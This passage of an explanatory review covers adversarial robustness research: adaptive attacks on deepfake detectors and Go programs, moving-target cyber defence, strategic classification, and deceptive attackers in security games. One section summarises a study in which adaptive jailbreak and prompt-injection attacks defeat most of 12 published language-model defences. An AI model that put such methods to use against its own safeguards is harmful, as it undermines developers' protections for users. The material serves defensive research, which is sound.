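With images from a different source, one-step training made the detectors worse than no adversarial training, by 13 points if the attacker used the same model and 10 if not. Training on all three attacks, the best defence in the first column, also made them worse. Training on the frequency attack was the only defence that helped in both of the last two columns. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned the traces that attacks leave in one collection of images, and that relying on these traces led to errors in another.

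The paper's summary figures lead to different conclusions about which training helped, because they compare the average success rate of three attacks after retraining with the success rate of a single attack before it. By those figures, multi-step training reduced successful attacks by 10% in the third column, but the average over the three attacks rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Frequency training appears to have done slight harm in that column, although the average fell to 47.5%.

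Some of the errors on the second collection would have occurred without an attack. Even on unaltered images, the detectors were much worse at separating real faces from fakes in that collection than in the one they had trained on. Adversarial training slightly improved that separation, so a general loss of skill does not explain the harm.

The first column is also a less demanding test than it appears, because Serrano and colleagues prepared the attacks on the original detectors, before retraining. The 1.1% is therefore the success rate of those earlier attacks against the retrained detectors. The benchmark does not include an attacker who studied the retrained detectors.

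### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Tseng, McLean and colleagues did give the attacker that opportunity in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go should favour the defender because the attacker can only make legal moves, one side's win is the other's loss, and the best programs play far better than people. If training against simulated opponents fails in Go, the cause cannot be an attack outside the legal moves.

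*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones, a trap that people can easily learn to avoid. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, so the lack of a known successful attack in those years was poor evidence that none existed.

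Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions based on the attack to the program's training. In the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. In the third, they built a program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to see whether the network design caused the weakness.

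The first two defences worked against the adversaries they were built for. The program trained on special positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the ninth round lost only a few percent of its games to earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each finished program. The more positions a program examines before each move, the better it plays:

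| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
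| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used variations on the original ring. The differences hardly matter to a human player, but the programs had learned to handle only particular versions of the trap. The adversary in the first row used a different trick, which KataGo's developer had not anticipated.

The defences still had some value. Extra thinking time almost eliminated one attack, cutting its win rate from 81% to 4%, and when the program had a lot of thinking time, the new adversaries usually did less well than the original had against the undefended program. But the adversaries took relatively little computation to train. The one with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, and the final adversary in the series needed 26%.

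Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They conclude that training against a large enough collection might work if someone could generate varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, as in the network-defence experiments. The nine rounds produced only variations of one kind of attack, so the results do not rule out success with a more varied set.

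### Language-model defences before and after adaptive attacks

Attackers of language models write in ordinary language, which makes the range of possible attacks even harder to define. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email.

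Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic methods that ignored the defence, and attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and adjusted it using the results of earlier attempts. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

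Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, either by marking trusted text or by repeating the request. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, fixed attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence adds a protective instruction that its developers had optimised against simulated attacks, but two kinds of adaptive attack beat it 96% and 98% of the time. Three others trained the model itself on examples of attacks, which is the closest parallel to adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues count none of the 12 defences as robust.

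In a contest run for the same study, more than 500 people tried to get past defences. They succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Participants made 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the request. These are counts, not success rates, so they do not show that the second defence is stronger.

The shortfall is as large as in any experiment in this field, but the regret is unclear because the 12 evaluations used different tests, and Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank the defences or find the best achievable one. For the three defences based on added instructions, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence. Those defences may have done little more than block the attacks on the list.

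### How many attempts the attacker gets

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, however hard it was to find, but not how often real attackers will exploit it. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In some tests, the attacker could also see the model's internal workings or the probabilities behind its answers, which members of the public often cannot.

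A fairly strong defence can fail simply because the attacker gets many attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender closes the attacker's account after five attempts, that chance is 4.9%. Which figure applies depends on whether the defender can detect and stop repeated attempts.

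Limiting attempts helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues transferred attacks between image classifiers without first making any attempts on the target. An attacker with a similar model, or a private copy of the same one, can search for as long as their resources allow and then use only the attack that worked.

For this reason, Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computation needed to train a winning adversary. An adversary trained for the equivalent of about 500 days on one graphics processor won over 60% of games against the program from their ninth round when the program examined 256 positions per move. At 1,024 positions, training took slightly more than four times the computation. At 4,096, the adversary's progress stalled at a 4% win rate after about 1,400 processor-days.

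## Estimating the attacker from observed attacks

Adaptive attackers improve by watching how a defence responds. A defender who faces many attacks can likewise use them to estimate the attacker's behaviour instead of assuming it.

### A defence that re-estimates after every attack

A moving-target defence keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its programming language or database, so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Each switch costs money or interrupts service, so the defender must decide when one is worthwhile. Many earlier methods did this by solving a Stackelberg game with assumed attacker payoffs. *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024) drops those payoffs and uses observed attacks to estimate which types of attacker are active.

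Their main test is a web application that can run on PHP or Python, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. The attackers are a mainstream hacker, a database hacker and an unknown type. At each step:

1. The defender chooses a configuration using its current policy, and an attack follows.
2. The defender observes whether the attack succeeded and which type of attacker was responsible. Attacks that fit no known type count as unknown.
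3. The defender halves all its earlier counts of successful attacks. If the new attack succeeded, the defender adds 1 to the count for that type in that configuration.
4. The defender divides each count by the type's success rate, because a type that often fails must have attacked more often than its successes suggest. Scaled to add up to 1, the results are the estimated shares of attacks.
5. For each configuration, the defender multiplies each type's share by its success rate and by the loss it causes, and adds up the results. The defender then re-solves its decision problem, weighing these expected losses against switching costs over all future steps, with each step counting 10% less than the one before.

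Suppose the counts for PHP with MySQL are 0.64 for the mainstream hacker, 0.70 for the database hacker and zero for the unknown type. Dividing the first two counts by those types' known success rates, 0.32 and 0.70, gives 2 and 1, so the estimated shares are two-thirds and one-third. An unknown attacker then breaks in. The old counts halve to 0.32 and 0.35, and the unknown type's count becomes 1. The defender assumes a success rate of 1 for a type it knows nothing about, so the shares become 40%, 20% and 40%. A second unknown break-in raises the unknown share to 67%.

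The overall chance that an attack succeeds changes with these shares, but the success rate of each known type stays fixed. The defender must know those rates and the losses in advance, and must recognise the attacker's type after each attack.

### An unknown attacker appears

Bose and colleagues ran the defence ten times, for 1,000 steps each time. The unknown type made 15% of attacks, except between steps 330 and 660, when it made 90%. The method's average reward was 13% higher than that of an earlier learning method called FPL-MTD, 34% higher than that of a simple trial-and-error rule, and 56% higher than that of random switching. When the attackers instead watched the defender and chose the most harmful attack, the advantages were 15%, 20% and 52%.

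These percentages understate the differences in losses, because every reward includes a constant 200 points per step. A defender that loses 20 points per step scores 180, and one that loses 41 scores 159. The first loses about half as much, but its score is only 13% higher.

The web application is also an easy test of adaptation. The expected loss per step, calculated from the paper's success rates and losses on the assumption that the mix of attackers is the same in every configuration, is:

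| Configuration | Unknown type makes 15% of attacks | Unknown type makes 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 32.0 | 72.2 |
| Python, MySQL | 27.9 | 64.4 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 36.3 | 80.7 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 16.6 | 1.0 |

Python with PostgreSQL is best in both periods, because the unknown attacker cannot break into it. A defender who switched to it at the start and learned nothing more would have had the lowest expected loss throughout. The competing methods did worse partly because they overweighted the immediate switching cost. The result is therefore good evidence for planning ahead, but weak evidence that the method can adapt when the best response changes.

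A second test, on a network with two machines, does require a change. The unknown attacker does 100 points of damage to one machine, and the best reply is to take that machine offline. The method kept it offline as much as possible, while the other methods did not, and its rewards were 15% to 23% higher than theirs. However, in the paper the defender loses reward for taking a machine offline but not for leaving it offline, which understates the harm to a company that needs the server.

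The estimates can also become outdated. Halving reduces every type's count by the same proportion, so the estimated shares for a configuration change only when an attack on it succeeds. A defender who stops using PHP gets no new evidence about it, and can keep expecting the unknown attacker there long after that attacker has left.

### Learning with less prior knowledge

FPL-MTD, the strongest competitor in the web test, needs much less information. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri designed it in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) for a defender who knows nothing about the attackers or the system's vulnerabilities and sees only its own loss after each step. The method estimates each configuration's average result, adds random noise, subtracts the cost of switching and picks the configuration with the best total. It makes a completely random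 choice 0.7% of the time. Since the defender sees results only for the configuration in use, the method gives more weight to results from configurations it rarely chooses.

A second version, FPL-MaxMin, starts with a list of vulnerabilities and the frequency of each attacker type. It assumes that each type will use the vulnerability with the worst estimated result for the defender.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared both methods with an optimiser that knew every payoff on both sides. On 20 simulated problems, with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities each, the learning methods did about as well as the optimiser and occasionally slightly better. On a smaller problem with four configurations, no method was clearly best. The optimiser did badly there because, despite knowing the attacker's payoffs, it treated every step as a separate game and switched configurations about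 500 times in 1,000 steps. A better informed defender could probably beat the optimiser, so the learning methods' similar results do not prove that their regret was close to zero.

Learning is weakest at the start, when all the estimates are zero. Switching costs then dominate the choice, so the defender tends to stay where it is even under attack. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest making more random choices in the early steps.

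FPL-MTD can also react slowly later, because it averages over all past steps. If a configuration loses 0.1 per step for 330 steps and then starts losing 0.7, its average loss takes another 165 steps to reach 0.3. Bose and colleagues' method reacts after one or two successful attacks, but a few unusual attacks can mislead it just as quickly.

### Inferring the attacker's actions

These methods estimate who is attacking or how much harm the attacks do. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) tried to infer each of the attacker's actions in CAGE 2, the simulated company network.

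The data consist of 10,000 recorded steps of play against each of the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. One neural network takes the defender's own action and its observations before and after that action, and produces a short numerical code for the attacker's hidden action. A second is trained to predict the later observation from that code, which forces the code to carry useful information. A third learns to reproduce the codes, and a fourth translates them into named actions and targets.

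| Attacker | Accuracy when the exact machine must be right | Accuracy when only the section of the network must be right |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Meander | 77.7% | 97.5% |
| Starts as Meander, then becomes B-line | 83.8% | 95.9% |

The networks had no extra training on the attacker that changes strategy, but that attacker only combines two familiar policies. If the system has no learned policy for an attacker, it records what happens for later analysis. The translation step also needs examples labelled with the attacker's true actions. Samaddar and colleagues took these from the simulator, but a real intruder would not supply them.

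Samaddar and colleagues did not measure whether the predictions improve the defence. B-line was more predictable than Meander, yet the network had a fully compromised machine in 903 of 10,000 steps against B-line and in only 82 against Meander. Knowing what an attacker has just done is useful only if the defender can respond well, and the researchers leave training such a defender to future work.

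### What a regret bound promises

Some learning methods come with a regret bound, a mathematical guarantee that limits the defender's regret. Regret is the defender's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss from the best single strategy chosen with hindsight. The bound is useful if it grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a spam filter's regret over T messages is at most 5√T mistakes. Over a million messages, that is at most 5,000 extra mistakes, or 0.5%. Over 10,000 messages the limit is 5%, and over 100 it is 50%. The filter could be wrong on every one of the first 25 messages and still meet the bound. A regret bound therefore guarantees little about early performance, and it does not limit the damage from any one mistake.

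The value of the guarantee also depends on whether the hindsight comparison accounts for the attacker's reactions to the defender. External regret is calculated as if the attacks would have been the same whatever the defender did, while policy regret includes the attacks that a different strategy would have provoked.

An attacker might decide what to do based only on the defender's first configuration, breaking into every configuration from then on if it is X and leaving if it is Y. A defender who starts with X has no external regret, because every configuration would have failed against those attacks. But its policy regret grows by a full loss in every round, because starting with Y would have prevented all the attacks. The defender cannot learn this before choosing its first configuration, and another attacker might do the reverse. Bose and colleagues prove that for any moving-target strategy,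 some adaptive attacker makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. Their good results therefore hold only for particular attackers.

Classifiers have the same problem when people change their features in response to the rule. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study a learner that sees only the altered features, never the originals or the manipulation costs. They bound its Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier. The average regret shrinks over time. The result covers many possible cost functions, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that it assumes only unqualified people respond.

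Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that, in some cases, any sequence of classifiers with low external regret can have Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and that the reverse can also happen.

Not knowing which manipulations are possible can make learning much slower. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes an algorithm by Ahmadi and colleagues for a learner who knows the possible manipulations. Its number of mistakes is at most proportional to Δ ln N, where N is the number of candidate classifiers and Δ is roughly the number of alterations available to any one person. If the learner does not know the possible manipulations, any guaranteed limit on mistakes must grow in proportion to N, according to a result by Shao and colleagues that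 *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) cites. With 1,000 candidates and ten alterations, and ignoring constants, the limit is about 69 mistakes for a learner who knows the possible manipulations and 1,000 for one who does not.

Such mistakes may be tolerable in a spam filter, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue that they are not in areas such as epidemic vaccination, where results matter immediately, or conservation, where one bad round could do great harm. Experimenting with school tests may be unethical. Their method of planning for a range of costs is meant for such cases.

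### When a wrong model still helps

Learning is faster if the defender starts with a model of how people respond, even a wrong one. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyses a method in which the defender deploys a variety of classifiers, records how people respond, and fits the parameters of a response model to those records. The defender then chooses the classifier that would do best if the fitted model were true.

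They prove that the chosen classifier's extra loss, compared with the best classifier, is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all classifiers, between the true loss and the loss predicted by the best-fitting version of the model. The statistical error comes from limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the model can underestimate the loss of the chosen classifier and overestimate the loss of the best one.

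With more data, the statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, but the misspecification error stays the same. A model-free method, which assumes no response model, has no misspecification error but can learn very slowly. For one such method, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters in the classifier. With five parameters and 10,000 observations, this term is about 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the model-based method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The model-free method would need a trillion observations to reach 0.01.

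A wrong model therefore helps as long as its misspecification causes less error than a model-free method would have with the same data. With enough data, the model-free method is more accurate.

The earlier threshold example, with scores uniform from 0 to 10 and a qualifying mark of 5, shows that a wrong model can be harmless. Suppose half the population can raise their scores by 2 and half by 3, but the defender assumes everyone has the same reach. Lin and Zrnic suggest estimating the reach from the number of people whose scores land exactly on the threshold. With a threshold of 7, a quarter of the population ends up there, so the estimated reach is 2.5 and the new threshold is 7.5, which misclassifies 5% of people. No threshold does better, even one chosen with full knowledge of the two groups, so the wrong model causes no regret. A defender who ignored manipulation and set the threshold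 at 5 would misclassify 25%.

Suppose that the same people overshoot the threshold by varying amounts. Few of them stop exactly at 7, so the defender estimates a reach close to zero, lowers the threshold to about 5 and misclassifies about 25% of people. This could realistically happen, because Jagadeesan and colleagues found no pile-up at the cutoff in the American credit scores they examined. A model can be wrong about every individual's reach and still give a good threshold, but an error about where people stop can ruin the estimate.

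If the model is right about 95% of people and the other 5% behave unpredictably, misspecification shifts the estimated error rate by at most 5 percentage points. With plenty of data, the classifier's regret is then at most 10 points. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a bound on how far the classifier's parameters can be from the best ones, under stricter mathematical conditions.

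Lin and Zrnic's experiments agree with the theory. In one, simulated people had manipulation costs that rose faster than in the assumed model. The method quickly settled on a classifier that still had some regret, while a model-free search improved slowly. Ordinary retraining also settled quickly on a suboptimal classifier.

The guarantee covers only the final classifier, not the losses from randomly chosen classifiers that the defender may have to deploy to collect varied data. Lin and Zrnic also acknowledge that the method may be of little use to a defender who knows too little to choose a reasonable family of models.

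### Attackers who imitate another type

An attacker who knows the defender is learning can choose attacks that mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from an attack on either target when it is unguarded. The attacker gains 3 from such an attack on A and 1 from such an attack on B.

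| Attacker's behaviour | Probability of guarding A | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Acts as if A were worth only 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The attacker doubles both its own gain and the defender's loss by imitating someone who values the targets equally. The defender cannot detect the deception, because the attacker behaves exactly as an attacker who really valued them equally would.

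Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in standard security games, an attacker free to imitate any type can always do best by making the defender learn to play the defender's own maximin strategy. The attacker can usually do this by imitating one who wants whatever harms the defender most. The defender could have found its maximin strategy without any information about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. In the earlier two-target game, this deception would raise the defender's loss from 1.2 to 1.67.

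The maximin guarantee still limits the loss, provided the attacker keeps behaving as it pretended to. But suppose the attacker in that game pretends that A is worth only 1. The defender learns to guard A 20% of the time and expects to lose 0.4. If the attacker then attacks A, the defender loses 8. Gan, Guo and colleagues leave out this possibility because the change in behaviour would alert the defender, but the alert may come too late if the first such attack is very damaging.

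Their countermeasure is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy, which specifies the strategy it will use for each attacker type it might learn. The defender designs the policy so that attackers don't benefit from imitating another type. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, illustrate this with a poacher and two conservation areas, only one of which the defender can patrol at a time. The defender gains 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 for missing the poacher. Either type of poacher loses 1 if caught. Type A gains 3 from a successful hunt in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while type B gains 1 in either area.

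Against an honest type A poacher, the defender patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. Against type B, it divides its time equally and expects 0. A type A poacher who imitates type B therefore faces fewer patrols in area 1, which raises the poacher's expected payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 0.5 to 0.

The remedy is to patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time after learning "type B". A real type B poacher then prefers area 2, and the defender expects −0.005 instead of 0. A type A poacher imitating type B must also go to area 2 and expects to lose 1/3 there, so he does better by being honest. If the types are equally common, the defender's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475, almost the 0.25 it would get if all poachers were honest. The defender achieves this by giving up the favourable tie-breaking that the standard solution relies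 on.

The harm from ignoring imitation varies widely between games. Gan, Xu and colleagues construct one game in which ignoring it reduces the defender's payoff from 0.5 to almost nothing, and another in which deception leaves both sides better off. In Gan, Guo and colleagues' simulations with randomly generated attacker types, the loss was usually marginal. The loss became large when the possible types included an attacker who wanted whatever harmed the defender most, but the defender's best policy then recovered much of it.

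That policy requires a list of possible attacker types. It is quick to compute in standard security games, but in general Stackelberg games even a good approximation can be intractable. Gan, Guo and colleagues also offer a rule for unknown types that randomly selects which of the tied targets the attacker is led to choose. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that an attacker can compute near-optimal false payoffs even when the possibilities are unlimited.

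None of these papers tests whether real attackers imitate others in this way, but moving-target defences could be easy to fool. In the web example, two successful attacks raised the unknown type's estimated share from zero to 67%.

### How many attacks the defender can observe

Estimating one attacker type's share of attacks to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take around 100 independent observations. A large mail service receives that many spam messages almost immediately, and each mistake does little harm. An airport may not have 100 serious attacks in its history, and the losses from that many would be unacceptable.

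The defender must also be able to see the attacks, and the observed attacks must be reasonably representative. Spam that users report is fairly easy to count, but an intruder who copies files unnoticed adds nothing to the defender's records. Patrol records likewise omit undetected poaching, and collecting more records does not fix this.

Finally, the attacker has to stay the same long enough for the defender to use what it has learned. A defender that needs 100 attacks to recognise a new type gains little if that type changes its methods after 50. If attacks are frequent and visible and each does little damage, the defender can keep learning, as long as imitation is difficult or unprofitable. When attacks are rare or hidden, the defender still depends on its original assumptions about the attacker, so it has to choose a defence that works even if they are somewhat wrong.
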